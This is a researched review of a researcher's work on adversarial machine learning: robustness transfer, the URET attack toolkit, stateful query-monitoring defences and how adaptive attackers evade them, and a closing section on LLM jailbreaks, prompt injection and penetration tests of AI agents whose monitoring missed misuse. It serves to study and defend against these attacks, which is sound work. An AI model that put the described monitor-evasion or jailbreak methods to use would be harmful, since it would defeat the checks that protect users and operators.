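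$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y)-\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{next}})\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $p_y$ is the chance that the classifier gives a noisy copy the right label, and $p_{\text{next}}$ is the chance of the most likely wrong one. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With $\sigma=0.25$, chances of 90% and 10% give a radius of about 0.32, and chances of 99% and 1% give about 0.58. (The radius is a straight-line distance across all the pixels together.)

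The radius depends only on how the classifier labels noisy copies, so the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities $z_T$ on those copies:

$$L=\big\lVert z_T(x+\eta)-z_S(x+\eta)\big\rVert_2$$

Here $\eta$ is the random noise and $z_S$ is the student's output. The team called this method Certified Robustness Transfer and compared it with SmoothMix, which they considered the best existing method. On CIFAR-10, training three newer networks took 96 hours with SmoothMix and 12 hours with transfer. The students lost no robustness, since the average certified radius was slightly larger than with SmoothMix for all three networks (for example, 0.558 against 0.516).

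Those 12 hours do not include the 19 hours spent training the teacher. The team also tested the method without an existing teacher, by training a small teacher first and then a larger student. This took 10 hours in total, compared with 19 hours to train the larger model directly, and the average radius was slightly smaller (0.540 against 0.550).

The results were worse on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A ResNet50 student had an average radius of 0.661, about the same as its smaller teacher's, while direct training with SmoothMix gave 0.799. Vaishnavi and colleagues stressed that the student matched its teacher, but a company choosing how to train a model would care more that direct training did better. The method seems worthwhile for small images but doubtful for large ones, unless the company already has a strong teacher.

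The third paper, *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2024), tested a different kind of transfer on 12 tasks. In this kind, developers train a model on one large dataset and then adapt it to a new task with little data. Transfer learning could improve robustness, but the improvement came from higher accuracy on ordinary inputs, not from robustness carried over from the original task. This doesn't contradict the 2022 results, in which teacher and student did the same task, but it suggests that developers can't count on a robust general-purpose model to stay robust when they adapt it to a new task.

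### URET, a testing tool for more than images

PGD's small numerical changes don't work on web addresses, loan applications or computer programs, because they may be impossible to make or may break the input. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents the Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit, an open-source toolkit for testing AI systems that take such inputs. Eykholt and Taesung Lee contributed equally as first authors, so this is one of the IBM projects that Eykholt clearly helped to lead.

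The user gives URET an input, a model and a list of permitted transformations. The user can also add rules, for example that one column of a table must always equal the sum of two others. URET treats the task as a search through a graph, in which each point is a possible input and each link is one transformation. It scores a candidate $z$ by how badly the model does on it:

$$\text{score}(z)=L\big(F(z),y\big)$$

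where $F$ is the model and $y$ is its answer for the original input. In the most thorough setting, URET tries every permitted change, keeps the few candidates with the highest scores, and repeats the process from there. It stops when the model's answer changes or when it reaches the limit on the number of transformations.

One of the paper's tests involved domain names. Some malware generates large numbers of random-looking names and contacts its operators through one of them, so that defenders can't just block a fixed address. Eykholt and colleagues tested a classifier that detects such names with 93% accuracy. URET could insert, delete or replace letters and digits up to three times per name, but could not change the ending, such as ".com". For instance, it might change "lfjx.com" to "lfjz.com" and to "lkfjx.com", then continue from whichever scored better.

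The thorough search fooled the classifier on 85% of 2,000 names, with an average of 1.24 changes per success. Random changes succeeded on 23%. For the half of the names that were legitimate, success meant making a harmless name look malicious.

The altered names also made better training data. The classifier turns each name into 20 numbers, and a defender can run PGD on those numbers, but the altered numbers may not match any real name. The table shows how the classifier performed against real altered names after the team retrained it.

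| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 19% |
| Adversarial, with PGD on the 20 numbers | 82% | 29% |
| Adversarial, with names altered by URET | 92% | 45% |

Training on real names more than doubled accuracy under attack without reducing ordinary accuracy, though the classifier still failed on more than half of the attacked names.

URET's results are only as realistic as the user's list of transformations. A domain name with one letter changed is a different address, so a real attacker would also have to register it and make the malware look for it. The toolkit can't check whether the attacker could do that.

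Eykholt and colleagues also considered whether releasing the toolkit would help criminals. Another group had kept a similar tool private for ethical reasons. The IBM team published theirs, arguing that attackers can build such tools anyway and that defenders need them to study attacks.

### Poisoned data, shared training and intrusions

Eykholt has also contributed to several projects that other people appear to have led. For example, *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (2023), by Nathalie Baracaldo and colleagues including Eykholt, tested several defences against poisoned training data and found that many made the model less fair to some groups in the data. This may be partly because removing suspicious examples can also remove unusual but genuine ones. Eykholt was second author, after Baracaldo, on an earlier version presented at a workshop.

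Eykholt has also worked on federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. Someone who breaks into the server can sometimes reconstruct much of the private data from those changes. Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues proposed splitting the server's job among several machines in *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (2021), and developed the idea further in *DeTA* (2024).

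DeTA works because the usual ways of combining participants' changes to a model treat each parameter separately. To average one parameter, a server needs everyone's value for it, but not the rest of the model or the parameter's position in it. Every participant therefore cuts its update into the same pieces, shuffles each piece in the same secret order, and sends the pieces to different servers. The order changes every round. The servers also run inside hardware that encrypts their memory, but the shuffling should protect the data even if that hardware fails. DeTA trained models as accurately as ordinary federated learning, with little slowdown. It assumes that participants are honest, so it offers no protection against poisoning. The paper lists its authors alphabetically and names Zhongshu Gu and K. R. Jayaram as corresponding authors, which suggests that Eykholt did not lead the work.

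*EdgeTorrent* (King, Shu and colleagues, 2023) represents activity as a graph that changes over time, so that a system can look for intruders in real time. Eykholt was the fourth of its six authors.

### What he is working on now

Eykholt's latest known paper is *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, the October 2024 critique of research on evasion attacks. His current research focus is unclear because there appears to be no later paper, talk or IBM page that describes it. Patents naming him as an inventor came out in 2023 and 2025, but they are based on applications from years earlier, so they are weak evidence of what he does today.

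## Why does he think the field studies the wrong attacks?

Eykholt argues that researchers assume attackers have too much access and defenders have too few protections. Researchers studying an attack may assume full access to a model that its owner would normally keep on a guarded server. Those proposing a defence then have to show that the model can withstand the same attacker without help from the system around it. He made part of this case in a 2020 talk, and he and his co-authors have since developed it in a testing framework and a long critique.

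### Planning for the worst

Security engineers usually plan for the strongest attacker, because whatever stops that attacker should also stop weaker ones. In the talk, at Stony Brook, Eykholt argued that this rule no longer held in machine learning. Many published defences were designed to stop white-box attackers but usually failed against black-box attackers, who know less about the model. These defences made adversarial examples harder to find without making the model better at labelling them. He concluded that researchers should judge defences by black-box tests instead. In *Beware the Black-Box*, published the same year, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) similarly complained that recent work on defences concentrated on white-box attacks and did not properly examine black-box ones.

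The pattern looks impossible at first, because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. If $B$ is the set of black-box attacks and $W$ the larger set of white-box attacks, a model's worst accuracy must satisfy

$$\min_{a\in W}\mathrm{acc}(a)\;\le\;\min_{a\in B}\mathrm{acc}(a).$$

A defence that survives everything in $W$ therefore survives everything in $B$. The failures happened because researchers had tried only a few of the attacks in $W$, often standard gradient attacks that the defence had made ineffective. That is a reason to add black-box tests, but at least as good a reason to run better white-box ones.

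Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took the second view in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. They defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) later broke thirteen more defences with attacks tailored to them, although the inventors had tried to run such attacks themselves. These results gave reviewers good reason to distrust new defences.

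In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) drew on these lessons to advise researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to try as hard as they can to break it. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A model's parameters don't meet either condition well, because retraining takes a lot of computation and an attacker can often build a working substitute from the model's answers.

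They also gave a reason for worst-case testing that has nothing to do with criminals. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will reveal the fault with a probability of only

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx 0.1\%.$$

A strong attacker who searches for a failure and finds none is much better evidence that the system is reliable.

But Carlini and colleagues conceded part of Eykholt's point. They wrote that a spam filter whose attacker has no direct access to the model needs a very different evaluation from a car's vision system. They also doubted that many real attackers have a financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs.

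### Ares, a war game for models

In *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022), Eykholt, the third author, and three researchers at Stony Brook built software for studying attacks in a more realistic setting. They blamed industry's lack of interest partly on an "unmotivating" threat model, since only someone with inside access could have everything a white-box attacker needs. They cited a small survey in which companies knew about adversarial examples but had no tools to deal with them. One response was that the subject "looks futuristic".

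Ares models attack and defence as a game in which the two sides take turns. The user decides whether each query gives the attacker the gradient, the probability of every label, or only the top label. A game can end when the model makes a mistake, the defender detects the attack, or time runs out. Most tests report only the share of images on which an attack fools the model. Ares also counts how many rounds the defence lasts, which matters if the defender can use the time to respond.

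The first trial, presented by Ahmed and colleagues at the IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops, was still white-box. It tested a "moving target" defence, which switches at random between several models when responding to the attacker. With ordinary training, a single ResNet-18 image classifier lasted 2.3 rounds on average. With adversarial training it lasted 8.4, and a group of three different adversarially trained models lasted 9.7. Extra models helped little because their gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, so what the attacker learned from one also worked on the next. The researchers left black-box games and attack detection to future work.

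### The 2024 critique

Eykholt, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and Rahmati discussed detection and set out the whole argument in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They traced the field's habits to a standard set by Athalye and colleagues, which assumes that the attacker knows the defence and can query the model freely. This separates the model from the system it belongs to, so a defence counts only if it changes the model or cleans up its inputs. Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 evasion defences in IBM's own open-source testing library do one or the other.

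A real attacker has to find a way to reach the model and learn how it responds before trying to evade it. Security engineers call this stage reconnaissance, and it gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker. A website, for instance, locks an account after several wrong passwords, but in attack papers the attacker can usually keep guessing.

Their main example was a 2023 paper on hospital records. Hospitals can use a model to flag staff who open patient files without good reason. In the published attack, a nurse or doctor makes extra requests for records so that the model overlooks the improper one. The attacker has white-box access to the model and sees all or part of the access log.

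Eykholt and colleagues asked how a nurse would get access to a security model that the IT department runs. They also calculated how much of the access log an attacker would need to know. An average week had 82,498 accesses, so the partial-knowledge version of the attack, which used 30% of the log, required knowing about 24,749 of them. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140. One patient can generate many accesses, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is still very large. With partial knowledge, the attack hid the target request 70% of the time, compared with 77% with the full log, but the share of covering requests that escaped notice fell from 100% to 25%. Someone in IT could get the missing information, but that person could also bypass the model.

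Eykholt and his co-authors chose this paper as typical without examining a sample, so the case shows that a leading conference accepted one attack with doubtful assumptions, not how common such attacks are. They also cited the 2018 paper on RP2 as an example of the many supposedly real attacks that give the attacker "extremely privileged access to the target model". Eykholt and Rahmati had both co-written that paper, though they don't mention this in the text.

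They then looked at four incidents from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems:

- Researchers found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had exposed source code and credentials through a badly configured server.
- Other researchers found that the email security company Proofpoint was revealing its model's scores in the headers of emails, and used them to build a substitute model.
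- Kaspersky's researchers attacked their own company's malware detector as a test.
- Two fraudsters in China fed fake faces to a facial recognition system and issued false tax invoices through a shell company.

Only the last was a crime, and it was hardly an adversarial example in the usual sense, since the fraudsters created lifelike images rather than slightly altering existing ones. In a separate study that Eykholt and colleagues cited, people running real phishing sites evaded a detector by blurring, cropping and misspelling, and none used a published attack algorithm.

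The four cases support the claim that attackers depend on reconnaissance. They also weaken the claim that attack papers assume attackers can do too much, because in all four the attacker had, or could have had, unlimited queries to a model. Eykholt and colleagues blame the defenders for allowing this. That may be fair, but an attack researcher could reply that the cases show unlimited queries are a realistic assumption.

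Finally, Eykholt and colleagues counted the papers on evasion at two major security conferences in 2023, IEEE Security and Privacy and USENIX Security, and found that 21 presented attacks and 4 presented defences. They also quoted reviewers who had rejected defences at a machine learning conference in 2020 because they suspected hidden gradients, though in one case the reviewer couldn't suggest a stronger test. The count doesn't include rejected papers, so it can't show whether reviewers were harsher on defences or received fewer good ones.

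### Catching the attacker in the act

To show what a system could do, the team attacked ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The white-box attack was PGD. The black-box attack, Square Attack, randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. The team ran 100 trials in each setting, and without monitoring, every attack succeeded. Against the adversarially trained model, PGD needed about 21 queries on average and Square Attack about 72.

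Successive queries in an attack are nearly identical, while ordinary users' queries mostly aren't. The team tried three detectors that store the last 50 queries and raise an alarm when a new one is too similar. One compares pixels, and the other two compare short fingerprints of the images. The better known of those two is Blacklight, which another group had published in 2022. The attacker now had to fool the model before setting off the alarm. The table shows how many of the 100 trials the defender won.

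| Training | Attack | Pixel comparison | Simple fingerprint | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD (white-box) | 65 | 51 | 59 |
| Adversarial | PGD (white-box) | 94 | 87 | 93 |
| Ordinary | Square Attack (black-box) | 66 | 83 | 76 |
| Adversarial | Square Attack (black-box) | 76 | 92 | 87 |

Adversarial training helped in every column. A more robust model forces the attacker to send more queries, and each query is another chance to detect the attack. The experiment therefore also supports using robust models, provided they aren't the only defense.

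The team's own tests confirmed that attackers who know about the monitoring can do better, though with more effort. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, including Eykholt's former adviser Atul Prakash, had already found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) that four such defences, including Blacklight, were highly vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. Eykholt and his co-authors replied that these attackers still have to spend time and money and may give themselves away, and that even a delay lets the defender respond. This is reasonable for a company with staff watching the alarms, but it is a more modest claim than the 87 and 93 wins suggest.

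The white-box figure is also the less informative of the two. An attacker who has the model's parameters can run PGD on a private copy and would have no reason to send each step to the defender's server. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, had proposed query monitoring five years earlier and were explicit about this limit. They wrote that it isn't feasible against white-box attackers, whose calculations the defender can't see, and that it can't detect attacks that use no queries at all. (Carlini and Wagner were also two of the three authors of the 2018 paper on hidden gradients, so the advocates of strict testing hadn't ignored the system around the model.)

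Eykholt and colleagues conceded that an attacker could build a substitute model and work offline, and they left model theft out of their study. This leaves a large gap, because query monitoring would miss Eykholt's own stop-sign stickers. The team computed them on its own copy of the classifier, and a car encounters the sign only when it drives past. Query monitoring suits online services, where the owner sees every attempt, much better than cars.

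False alarms are the other difficulty. A service with many users has to compare each query with those from all users, or an attacker can spread an attack over several accounts. To see whether this would cause false alarms for honest users, the team ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, and got none.

These were standard test sets, made up of distinct items. Real users upload the same photograph twice, send several shots from one burst, or try again with a resized copy. Even for traffic like the landmark photographs, zero alarms in 117,577 queries is consistent with a true rate of about 26 per million, which could mean many alarms a day at a large service. A convincing test would need logs from a working service. Catching more attacks also means flagging more innocent queries, a trade-off that Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, again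 including Prakash, analysed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

### When a robust model is worth having

The broader claim, that most systems need better safeguards around the model more than they need a robust model, has independent support. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper, compared the costs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as ordinary inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

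$$(1-p)(1-A)+p=1-A+z,\quad\text{so}\quad p=\frac{z}{A}.$$

In the 2024 experiment, adversarial training cut ordinary accuracy from 93.07% to 82.60%. By this formula, it would be worthwhile only if more than 11% of all inputs were attacks. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.13%.

Raff and colleagues concluded that most companies don't need robust models right away. They made exceptions for companies whose model or data thieves have already taken, and for products that customers can take apart, such as antivirus software. Cars arguably belong in the second group.

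### Language models and agents

The 2024 paper ends with a warning about large language models. Eykholt and his co-authors described jailbreaking and prompt injection as the new forms of evasion. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training, and prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the model reads. The researchers saw the old cycle starting again, in which developers add filters, attackers get past them, and the remaining advice is to train more. They wrote that "Safety alignment, a.k.a. adversarial training" adds relabelled attacks to the training data.

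The comparison fits that part of safety training but leaves a lot out. Developers also shape a model's behavior with human feedback on ordinary requests. And a jailbreak has no agreed size limit like the $\epsilon$ of image attacks, so it is harder to say what a robust language model would have to withstand.

Eykholt has since tested real products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes security tests that his IBM team ran in 2025 on two proprietary AI agents, programs that let a language model take actions such as running code. Both products had weaknesses much like those already known from open-source agents. In one, the existing monitoring missed the misuse because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. The paper is his most recent known one, which suggests that agents are now part of his work.

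In 2024, Eykholt faulted attack researchers for ignoring the safeguards around a model, but in these two products the safeguards were weak or missing. This seems to support the advice to defend the whole system, but weaken the assumption that real systems already have good defences.

Eykholt and colleagues also wrote that developers often rely for security on vague instructions to the model or on users who can't judge the risks. They recommended isolating the code that agents run, restricting what each agent can access, checking inputs and outputs, and keeping better logs. They asked researchers to supply ready-made tools so that developers don't have to become security experts. Similarly, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), including Earlence Fernandes, a co-author of the stop-sign work, argued that hardening a single model is useful but often insufficient, and that researchers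 should study the security of entire agent systems.

No one appears to have published a reply to the 2024 critique, and Eykholt does not appear to have commented publicly on AI regulation or on AI risks beyond security.
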